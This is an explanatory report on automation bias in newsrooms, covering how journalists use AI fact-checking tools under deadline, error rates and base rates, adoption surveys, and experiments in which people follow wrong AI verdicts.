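# Automation bias in newsrooms: AI fact-checking under deadline, independent verification and responsibility for errors

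## How newsrooms check facts and where AI tools come in

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and to discount, or not look for, information that contradicts it. It has become a practical concern in journalism because reporters and editors now use AI systems to check claims, quotations, photographs and video, often close to a deadline. An AI fact-check is an AI system's output on whether an item is true or authentic, with or without supporting evidence. Its conclusion (true, false, authentic, manipulated) is the verdict. The damage a wrong verdict does depends largely on what other checks are made before publication.

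### One claim, from post to correction

Suppose that at 4:10 p.m. a reporter on the news desk sees a new post with twenty seconds of video of a burning chemical plant and a caption saying that twelve workers are dead. She needs different evidence to check each of two claims, that the video shows this plant today and that twelve people died. For the video, she looks for the earliest upload, compares the buildings with satellite pictures and tries to reach whoever filmed it. For the deaths, she phones the fire service, whose spokesman confirms an explosion but will not give a number.

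So she looks for a second source and finds a union official, who also says twelve. If the official got the figure from the same post, the newsroom still has only one source. Independent verification means establishing a claim from evidence and reasoning that do not depend on the person or software tool being checked.

The desk editor reads the draft, asks how the reporter knows each claim, and decides whether the number can run with an attribution or has to wait. The copy desk, where one still exists, checks names, dates and sums and looks for contradictions. Copy editors seldom phone the fire service again, so most of the outside evidence comes from the reporter, and a mistake in it tends to reach publication. The story then goes out, perhaps first as a one-line alert. If the toll turns out to be two, the newsroom changes the text and adds a correction. An editor may also try to trace where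 the figure of twelve entered the story, which is easy only if somebody kept a record.

Fact-checking routines vary. A news agency may complete its checks in minutes, while some magazines employ checkers who call the sources again before anything is printed.

A published fact-check is a different product, an article assessing a claim that someone else has already made in public, such as a minister's statistic or a viral picture. Organisations such as Full Fact in Britain and Chequeado in Argentina produce them. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university centre that tracks them. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code obliges members to document and source each fact-check so that others can replicate it. Breaking stories have no such requirement, and their readers rarely learn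 whom reporters contacted to check them. Some news companies run their own fact-checking desks. But specialist fact-checkers question claims as their main job and usually choose which ones to check, so findings about them should be applied to general news desks with caution.

### What the tools return

AI can enter at any of these stages, and "an AI tool" may mean at least six different things. The earliest is claim detection, in which software reads transcripts, broadcasts or social media posts and picks out sentences worth checking. Full Fact and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita run systems that do this across millions of sentences, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). They use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and a newer version ranks claims by the harm they could do. Newtral, also Spanish, has a tool that monitors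 Telegram so its staff don't have to follow hundreds of channels by hand, according to the Reuters Institute's *JournalismAI Festival 2025* (2025). Journalists don't see the sentences the software passes over, so it largely determines what gets checked, even though it gives no verdicts. For *Fact-Checking Automation*, Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2025) observed and interviewed staff at Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab and found significant differences in both approach and outcome.

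Matching tools compare a new claim with existing fact-checks. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the Verification Plugin, a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. The journalist pastes in a web address, and the tool extracts the text, pictures and links and sends them to several services at once. One service searches a database of debunked claims using the first 100 characters of the text and shows any match that scores above 40, with a link to the original debunk. Another compares a longer stretch of the text, and a third looks for similar images. The journalist can easily judge a match by opening the old article and checking whether it concerns the same thing, but she cannot see candidates that scored 40 or lower. An empty result means only that the database holds no close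 match, which is to be expected for breaking news, such as a plant explosion ten minutes earlier.

Other systems retrieve evidence and give a verdict. They turn the claim into search queries, collect documents, select passages, and have a language model write a conclusion with links. The user sees the verdict, a short explanation and a handful of sources, but not the queries, the documents the system found and dropped, or whether the cited passages really produced the conclusion. Breaking news is hard for this design. At twenty past four, the web may hold little about the plant except the post and five pages that copied it, and a system that counts those pages as corroboration repeats the mistake with the union official. Some developers restrict the sources instead. AKILI Check, an assistant for the public in francophone Africa, draws on 50 trusted news outlets, which keeps out a lot of unreliable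 material but also excludes anything those outlets have not yet reported.

Detectors of manipulated or AI-generated media usually return a score. The plugin includes detectors for synthetic images and deepfakes. It also has tools that display evidence for the user to judge, such as a magnifier, a metadata reader and a viewer for C2PA data, which is a signed record of where a file came from. For text, the plugin shows a gauge with the percentage that is probably machine-written and sorts each sentence into one of four categories, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated".

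The developers trained the text detectors behind the gauge on English, Spanish and Russian and tested them on six related languages, but the interface also comes in Arabic and Japanese. The classifiers also vary in quality. Milner and colleagues report accuracy as F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The best detector of machine-written text scores about 0.85, while the classifier that labels persuasion techniques averages about 0.24 across 23 techniques. The developers publish these figures, and in response to user feedback they added pop-ups explaining what each classifier measures. The browser code is open, but the server code that connects it to the classifiers is private.

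Even a perfect deepfake detector would only show whether footage had been manipulated, but a reporter also needs to know whether it shows what the caption claims. Genuine footage of a different fire from five years ago should pass the detector, even though the caption would be false.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude accept any question and return fluent paragraphs, sometimes with links. The journalist may not be able to tell whether an answer comes from a fresh search or from the model's training, or how much her wording influenced it. Her editors may not know she used a chatbot. Chris Moran of the Guardian told the Reuters Institute conference that the tools that mattered had turned out to be the generic ones any journalist could open in a browser, and the newspaper shifted its effort from building products to compulsory training and internal tools.

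Agents automate more of the check than other AI tools do. Given the post, an agent plans the check, searches, opens pages, runs an image search, perhaps calls a detector, and drafts a finding. It may log every step, which in principle leaves most of its work open to review, but the log can be too long for anyone to read before deadline, and it doesn't show leads the agent didn't follow. Some developers have a second AI system review the first, which helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

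### False alarms, misses and base rates

Any tool that sorts genuine items from fakes can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a genuine item that the tool flags as fake, and a miss is a fake that it lets through. Lowering the threshold at which the tool flags an item catches more fakes but also raises more false alarms. When a newsroom buys the tool, the vendor often chooses the threshold.

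How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items checked, which no vendor can supply. As an illustration, an imaginary detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine items. One realistic base rate for it is 16%. Tai Nalon, founder of the Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos, told the Reuters Institute conference that 16% of the 619 claims her team checked in 2025 involved AI-generated content, up from 7% the year before. Those claims had already drawn suspicion. For a picture desk's routine intake, the assumed base rate here is 1%.

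| Out of 1,000 items | 16% are fake | 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 144 | 9 |
| Fakes missed | 16 | 1 |
| Genuine items flagged | 84 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 8% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 2.1% | 0.1% |

If *b* is the base rate of fakes, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Both columns use the same detector, but nearly two in three flags are correct on the suspicious items, compared with one in twelve on the routine intake.

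The last row can also mislead. When only 1% of items are fake, a pass is right 99.9% of the time, but an editor who approved every item without checking would be right 99% of the time. A newsroom could use such a tool for months, find that its passes are almost always right, and conclude that the tool is much better at spotting fakes than it is.

### How many newsrooms use AI to verify

Fewer journalists use AI to check facts than to transcribe. The most careful figure comes from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which found that 12% of UK journalists used AI at least monthly for "fact-checking/verification/source assessment", compared with 49% for transcription or captioning, 33% for translation and 10% for first drafts of articles. Between August and November 2024, the researchers emailed 18,263 journalists chosen at random from a list of about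 40,000 and kept 1,004 respondents. They put the response rate at 5.5% or somewhat more, and the sample was older and more male than the census would suggest. Their definition of AI also included simple rule-based automation. The 12% figure is now two years old and probably too low.

A newer but less rigorous survey, *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026), covered 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026. AI had some part in transcription and translation in 78% of them. For the other editorial workflows, a group that includes "verification and plagiarism", the figure was typically between 21% and 40%. Fully agentic use was 4% or less in every workflow except transcription. The team recruited partly through LinkedIn, and most respondents were editors or executives, who may not know which AI tools their reporters use.

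*Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that 43% of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets use AI for "research and fact-checking". Abramo was reporting on behalf of Cision, the public-relations company that ran the survey. The figure combines two uses, so someone who asks a chatbot for background on a company counts the same as someone who asks it whether a quotation is real. When the Reuters Institute asked about the two separately, the figure for story research was 22%, nearly double the figure for verification.

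Specialist fact-checkers are well ahead of ordinary newsrooms in adopting AI. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their workflows and another 27.7% had tried them without adopting them. The share using none was 5.1%, down from 20% a year earlier. The network surveyed all its signatories in February 2026 and 141 organisations responded, 77.5% of the total, which is far better coverage than any survey of ordinary newsrooms achieves. The most common use of AI, at 77.4%, was "research or information gathering", which is again a broader category than verification.

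The Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, which catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025, also finds that newsrooms mainly build tools for summarising, drafting, transcription, translation and workflow automation. None of these sources measures how many journalists ask an AI system whether a claim is true and act on its answer. A reasonable guess is that a minority of journalists in ordinary newsrooms do so in 2026, more than an eighth and probably less than two-fifths.

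### The three-part claim

This growing minority raises three worries. The first is that journalists on deadline accept the tool's verdict too readily, even when it is wrong and a phone call would have shown the error. The second is that their own checking weakens, because the call seems unnecessary once a verdict is on the screen and because people who stop doing a task may get worse at it. The third is that it may be unclear who is responsible for a false death toll that has passed through a reporter, an editor and a detector whose vendor set its threshold. In the Reuters Institute survey, 57% of UK journalists said their main outlet used only AI tools made by other companies.

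In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 publications, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that editorial judgement is moving from journalists to language models without anyone having decided that it should. They identify automation bias as one of the mechanisms, and argue that responsibility becomes less clear as this happens. The review is interpretive, and they acknowledge that another team might have organised the same literature differently. It makes the claim plausible but does not measure how often this happens. Newsroom policies, where they exist, tend to call for human verification of AI outputs, according to the research centre CNTI (2026), but few give concrete instructions for doing it.

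The parts can also occur separately. A reporter may accept one wrong AI verdict without losing any skill, and an editor may answer publicly for a mistake that nobody in the newsroom can trace.

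## What automation bias is, and when relying on a tool is reasonable

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used cockpit computers that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computers were usually right, but people began to treat their messages as a substitute for looking at the gauges. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

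A picture editor makes an error of commission if he drops a genuine photograph of a fire at an industrial plant because a detector labels it AI-generated, even though the photographer is a regular contributor and another agency has a picture of the same smoke from a different angle. A copy editor who used to compare every quotation with the recording may now compare only those that software underlines as doubtful. If the software fails to mark a misattributed quotation and it is published, she has made an error of omission.

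The same published mistake can be an error of omission or of commission, depending on how the tool reports its results. If the software only flags suspect claims and misses a false one, an editor who publishes that claim makes an error of omission. If a chatbot answers "true" about the same claim and the editor publishes it, that is an error of commission.

Skitka also asked whether people follow bad instructions because they never look at the other evidence or because they look and discount it. For example, one reporter might not phone the fire service, while another phones, hears that nobody has died, and decides that the spokesman must not have the latest news. A rule requiring the phone call would help only the first reporter.

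In one experiment, Skitka had 80 undergraduates do a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

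These students thought the aid could be wrong. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this was a correlation among 39 students, so it cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

The correct information was on the same screen, whereas a reporter's check may take an hour of phone calls, which ought to make skipping it more tempting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. The report still defines automation bias much as Mosier and Skitka did, and concludes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

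### Complacency, anchoring, confirmation bias and justified trust

Complacency usually means a lapse in monitoring, as when a system has worked for months and the person who is supposed to watch it stops watching closely. Automation bias concerns the decision to side with the tool. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both and concludes that they overlap and that attention plays a central role in each. The two combine when the copy editor stops monitoring the unmarked quotations and so lets a wrong one through.

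Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one gets, whatever its source. If a detector's score of 87% leads the picture editor to conclude that an image is "probably fake", a colleague's offhand guess of 87% might have swayed him just as much. An experimenter could separate anchoring from automation bias by giving different people the same answer and telling only some of them that it came from a machine. Any extra weight those people give the answer is automation bias.

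Confirmation bias favours what a person already believes. A political reporter who thinks a minister is lying may accept an AI tool's "false" verdict at once but question a "true" one. If automation bias were the only influence, she would accept either verdict.

Justified trust can look exactly like automation bias from the outside. A copy editor who lets a spellchecker correct "goverment" without opening a dictionary is behaving sensibly, because the software is nearly always right about such words and a mistake would do little harm. Her trust is justified to the extent that it matches how accurate the tool has been on that kind of item. Judging whether an editor relies too much on a tool therefore requires knowing how accurate it is on the things she uses it for.

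### How to measure it

The standard measure of automation bias is how often people end up with the tool's answer when it is wrong. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.92 out of 6 wrong instructions (65%) and missed 2.44 out of 6 events that the aid failed to announce (41%). Some of those mistakes would have happened anyway, so the figures need a comparison group. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same unannounced events, so the aid can explain about 38 percentage points of the 41% miss rate.

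A rate over all cases mostly obscures how uncritically a person uses a tool, because it also depends on the tool's accuracy. If a tool is right in a share *a* of cases and a person adopts a share *r* of its mistakes, the adopted mistakes make up *r*(1 − *a*) of all cases. With *r* at 65% and *a* at 94%, that is 3.9%. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the figure drops to 0.65%, although the person still adopts 65% of its mistakes. Even if the better tool led the person to adopt 90% of its mistakes, the newsroom would see the figure fall from 3.9% to 0.9%.

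Total scores can mislead in the same way. Skitka's students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly with the aid and 83.68 without it, a modest improvement. Students with the aid gave 11.18 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where it worked properly, but 6.19 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The losses from relying on the aid when it was wrong therefore offset more than half of the gains. The split is approximate, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, right or wrong, as noticing it.

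### An editor with 1,000 claims

Suppose an editor has 1,000 claims to check, of which 100 are false. A tool flags 90 of the false claims and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 true ones. Without the tool, the editor would catch 80 of the false claims.

With the tool, she stops every false claim it flags, but it misses ten. If she checks the unflagged claims as carefully as before, she catches 80% of those ten and 2 pass. If trust in the tool has cut her catch rate on them to 20%, 8 pass. The standard measure rises from 20% to 80%, but the errors she lets through rise only from 0.2% to 0.8% of all 1,000 claims. Because 8 is fewer than the 20 she missed without the tool, anyone judging by the newspaper's corrections would conclude that the tool was working well.

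In this case, the tool could have prevented 18 errors but prevented only 12, so automation bias eliminated a third of the benefit. It eliminates more of the benefit when the tool is weaker.

| False claims the tool flags, out of 100 | False claims that pass: editor alone | Tool and careful editor | Tool and trusting editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 70 | 20 | 6 | 24 |

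If the tool catches 80 errors, as many as the editor does alone, using it could prevent 16 published errors. Because she trusts it, published errors still fall, but only by 4. If the tool catches fewer than 75, she publishes more errors with it than she did alone.

These numbers hold only if the claims the tool misses are no harder for the editor to catch than the others. If she and the tool rely on the same web pages, they will tend to miss the same claims, and even a careful editor will let more than 2 through.

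An editor who accepts every flag also drops or delays the 45 true claims, one for every two false claims she stops. Each is an error of commission, and readers are unlikely to complain about it because they never saw the claim.

### The argument for deferring to the tool

If a tool is more accurate than the person using it, following it seems reasonable. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of claims and an editor about 80%, each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about whether a claim is true, exactly one of them is right. The tool is right and the editor wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The tool is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83%. An editor who overrides it on a hunch will usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and a rule that gives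 her the final decision will put more errors into print than following the tool would.

This argument is strong, but the 80% is the editor's average and doesn't describe a reporter who has the fire chief on the phone. Knowing which answer is likelier also doesn't settle whether to publish. She can hold the death toll for an hour or attribute it to someone, and an 83% chance of being right is not enough if a false toll would do serious damage.

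Deference is also reasonable only under three conditions, any of which may not hold. The tool must be more accurate than the editor on average, it must stay more accurate on the new claims that news desks deal with, and the editor must have no good way of telling when it is wrong. If she can tell, she does better with appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

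### Average accuracy

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, which is already old. The test gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information. The standard models, using only what they had learned in training, scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across the labels). Models that reason at length before answering gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models, which rarely cited any source.

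The researchers then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the ones closest to the claim. Scores rose by an average of 233%. The best setup went from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information rather than by how they reason over it.

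In the experiment, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when a model received six summaries, the one about the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by copying that verdict. This is good evidence that AI can match a claim to an existing fact-check, but much weaker evidence that it can judge claims nobody has checked.

The low scores also need to be read with caution. A model was marked wrong if it answered "False" when PolitiFact's rating was "Pants on Fire", though an editor would cut the claim either way. No human checkers took the same test, and the newest model tested dates from March 2025.

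A year later, the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield gave a much more optimistic account in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026). In November 2026 he collected 82 photographs circulating on X, some authentic and some fake or wrongly captioned, and a fact-checking agent he had built finished checking them overnight. One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game together in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez dated their first meeting to about 2009. It also identified copies of the game's Xbox edition on the shelf behind the children, which was not released until June 2005.

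Caulfield calls the results brilliant and expects every fact-checker to be supervising a process like this by the middle of 2027, but he also writes that the output "requires human validation". He went through all 82 checks himself but gives no accuracy rate, and he was judging his own software. Many of the checks drew on earlier debunks. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in images made with some companies' AI tools, so he added that test to a couple of the checks by hand. Even if all 82 findings were right, the sample would be too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 3.6% (at 95% confidence). Validating them at five minutes each would take a person nearly seven hours. His report shows that an agent can now cheaply find evidence that experienced checkers might miss, but not how often an editor could safely publish the findings unread.

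Tests of other 2026 models give firmer numbers for related tasks. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put political and current-affairs questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, as they stood on 10 May 2026. It found that 8.9% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one false claim, but only 0.85% of ChatGPT's individual claims were false. If errors are spread randomly across claims, these rates imply about eleven claims per answer. A reporter who takes one date from such an answer has a less than 1% risk of copying an error, while one who pastes in the whole answer as background has a risk of about 9%. These figures may be too low because the AI judge, which ran partly on GPT-5.5 itself, counted a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it.

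Models check claims very well when they are given the evidence. In *SciTrue* (2026), a system that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.2 out of 100 in September at judging scientific claims against supplied evidence. The claims came in pairs, and the system used the pairing, which no newsroom could do.

Models are less reliable at explaining a verdict than at giving one. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document they are given. On 22 October 2026, the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correct verdict can therefore come with an invented detail in the explanation, which is the part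 a hurried reporter is likely to copy.

On other tasks, models have improved so fast that a figure from 2025 is a poor guide to their performance at the end of 2026. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports how well models could tell whether a person or an AI had written a document, and which of them had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, one of the models in the PolitiFact test, got both right for 27% of documents. GPT-5.2, from 2025, got both right for 59%, and the leading models of November 2026 reached 91%. Identifying an AI author is a different task from identifying a false claim, but fact-checking has probably improved too.

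For a settled fact with good evidence online, the best systems of late 2026 are probably more accurate than a general reporter with ten minutes to check it. This is a judgement, because none of these tests had reporters check the same claims as the systems.

### Accuracy on new claims

A model has no information about events after its training ends unless it searches. In October 2026, *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended, such as revised safety information on American drug labels. Without search, the models judged claims about these facts correctly between 45.7% and 58.4% of the time, close to guessing. With search, they got 97% to 100% of the study's control questions right. So an editor who asks a chatbot about today's news needs to know whether it searched, but can't always tell.

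The search result is also a favourable case because a revised drug label is a dated official document, which the model only has to find and read. Ten minutes after the explosion at the chemical plant, no official document gives the number of dead.

Researchers run most tests of AI fact-checking months or years after the claims appeared, when the web already holds corrections, official findings and often other people's fact-checks. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) estimated how much this later evidence helps, using a standard collection of real claims. When the system could use only evidence published before the claim, it was right 78.2% of the time. Adding later evidence raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. A newsroom on deadline should expect accuracy closer to 78.2%, and perhaps lower, since even that test included claims about matters that were already well documented.

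Testing models on recent claims doesn't fully solve the problem. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025, after the models' training had ended. For some of these claims, all six models tested wrote fact-checks that closely resembled the published ones. These claims concerned historical events or established policies that the models had already learned about. A high score on recent claims may therefore come largely from facts the models learned in training.

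Reporters have much less reason to defer to an AI fact-checking tool on breaking news than on a politician's past votes, especially when they can phone someone at the scene.

### Telling good verdicts from bad ones

Editors need a way to spot a tool's mistakes if they are to follow it most of the time and step in when it matters. How confident an answer sounds is a poor guide. Research by Columbia University's Tow Center found that chatbots can sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right, according to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). Citations can mislead too. Northwestern University researchers interviewed twenty people who get news from AI and found that they scanned answers for names such as CNN and the New York Times, and often didn't click the links. Some reasoned that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. Journalists may be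 warier than these news consumers, but an editor can't tell whether a source supports the verdict unless someone opens the link.

An editor who opens the links an AI tool provides can check whether a particular finding is correct, so she doesn't need to know how accurate the tool is on average. Caulfield's agent, for example, gave the date of the Gomez interview and linked to the announcement of the Xbox release, and a person could confirm both in a couple of minutes. If a deepfake detector gives her only a score, she can accept it, ignore it or start a check of her own. When two tools are equally accurate, she therefore has less reason to defer to the one whose evidence she can inspect, and a better chance of catching its mistakes.

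She can't reliably judge a tool from her own experience, because she mostly learns of its errors when somebody complains. As the base-rate example showed, a detector can be right for months just because fakes are rare. To learn how well it detects fakes, she would need to test it on items she already knows to be real or fake.

### A correct verdict that nobody read

Suppose the tool rates a minister's unemployment figure "true", the editor publishes it without reading the explanation or opening a link, and the figure is correct. The standard measure of automation bias doesn't count this case, because the tool was right. Whether the editor showed automation bias depends on what she would have done if the verdict had been wrong, and we can't tell that from a single correct case.

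Whether a journalist's trust in a tool is justified depends on her reasons for it. Imagine that she compared the tool's last 200 verdicts on official statistics with the published tables, found one mistake, and decided to let such figures through unchecked when an error would be easy to correct. Her trust is justified, even though she sometimes won't look, because she would have decided otherwise if she had found twenty mistakes. A colleague who accepts verdicts simply because they are on the screen may get the same result on a given claim, but he would have accepted them even if the tool had made twenty mistakes. It is fair to call his habit automation bias even when it does no harm.

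Neither of them has verified the figure. If the desk chief asks how they know it is right, both can say only that the tool returned "true". An editor might reasonably settle for that when the figure is a routine statistic and 200 comparisons back the tool. Those comparisons are not evidence about the twelve deaths at the plant, for which there is no published table to check against.

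## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI verdicts

Newsrooms seldom learn which of an AI tool's verdicts were wrong, but researchers running experiments know the correct answers and often decide which verdicts will be wrong. The participants are mostly members of the public or students, who work alone for a few dollars or course credit.

### Wrong and uncertain checks on headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the oldest of these experiments and the one closest to news work. It tested how fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in March 2023, affected belief in political news. The 2,159 participants matched the US population on age, gender, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed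 each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Within each half, some saw no fact-check, some always saw ChatGPT's, some could open it with a click, and some saw one written by a person.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%) and gave an uncertain answer on the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and gave an uncertain answer on 13. If uncertain answers count as wrong, it was right about 21 of the 40 headlines.

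The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower in the group that always saw ChatGPT's checks than in the group with no checks, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Human-written checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT had confirmed only three of the true headlines, which left little room for its checks to produce the same gain.

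The comparison also favours the human checks because each opened with a firm, correct statement that the claim was true or false. Participants were not randomly assigned to see human or ChatGPT checks, because the researchers collected the responses to human checks a year after the rest, at the request of reviewers. The experiment shows that correct, decisive checks help people and that the checks of a 2023 chatbot did not. It can't show whether people would treat the same check differently if a person had written it.

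The average does not show two kinds of harm. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which ChatGPT was uncertain rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 16.4). A typical uncertain answer was that the event was possible but that the model had no information about it. Readers may have taken "possible" as mild support, although two headlines are weak evidence for any general rule.

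Some people ignored correct verdicts too. Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's check, those who opened it were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly labelled as false than those who did not. The check is unlikely to have caused this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have decided whether they believed a headline before opening the check.

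### How often people follow a planted error

More recent experiments report much higher rates of acceptance, partly because they count something else. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) used seven reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

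Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. The wrong answers were assigned at random, so they did not depend on which puzzles the AI would have failed on its own. The three studies had 1,372 participants in total.

The main laboratory study gave 238 of its 359 participants access to a chatbot, which they opened on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. The data don't directly show that people stopped deliberating, because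 someone who thought hard about a puzzle and still settled on the chatbot's wrong answer would also count as having surrendered.

Many of those people would have been wrong anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, a loss of 14.3 points. They had opened the chatbot on 52.8% of those puzzles, so if it made no difference when they left it closed, the loss was about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it. Out of every 100 wrong answers people received, they copied about 80, and in roughly 27 of those cases they would otherwise have been right.

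The chatbot also helped when it was right, raising accuracy to 71.0%. Since it was right about half the time, people who had it scored about 51% overall, slightly better than the 45.8% scored by people who didn't. From these figures, the expected score with a tool that is right in a share *a* of cases is 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*), which exceeds 45.8 once *a* is above about 36%. Newsrooms can't use 36% as a threshold, because trained checkers get far more than 46% of ordinary facts right and because a tool's accuracy affects how much people trust it. But as with the editor and her 1,000 claims, people can follow four-fifths of a tool's errors and still get more right with it than without it.

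Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate when the chatbot had helped them. It averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it was not measurably lower among participants who had received more wrong answers.

### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose details that online text was unlikely to mention and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In July 2026 they also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three were wrong on the hardest question, about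 the car that a character in an Italian comedy drives, but they often got the others right.

Press coverage such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combined three results from the paper that come from different groups of people. With AI, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% among unpaid groups pooled across studies, confidence rose from 30% to 76% among the unpaid participants in Study 2, and "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in Study 1b. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

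| Study (participants) | "I don't know": without AI | With AI | Correct: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314), unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310), unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
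| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, and in the others participants had to ask for it. This made little difference.

The accuracy result depends largely on the choice of questions. The AI was almost always wrong on these questions, so anyone who believed it would score badly, and the fall from 27% to 9% does not estimate how accurate people are when they use ChatGPT. It does show that some people gave up correct answers, because the groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The collapse in "I don't know" answers depends less on the AI being wrong, since participants could not easily spot its errors. Nobody has tested whether the collapse would be as large with a tool that is usually right, in which case fewer "I don't know" answers would be welcome.

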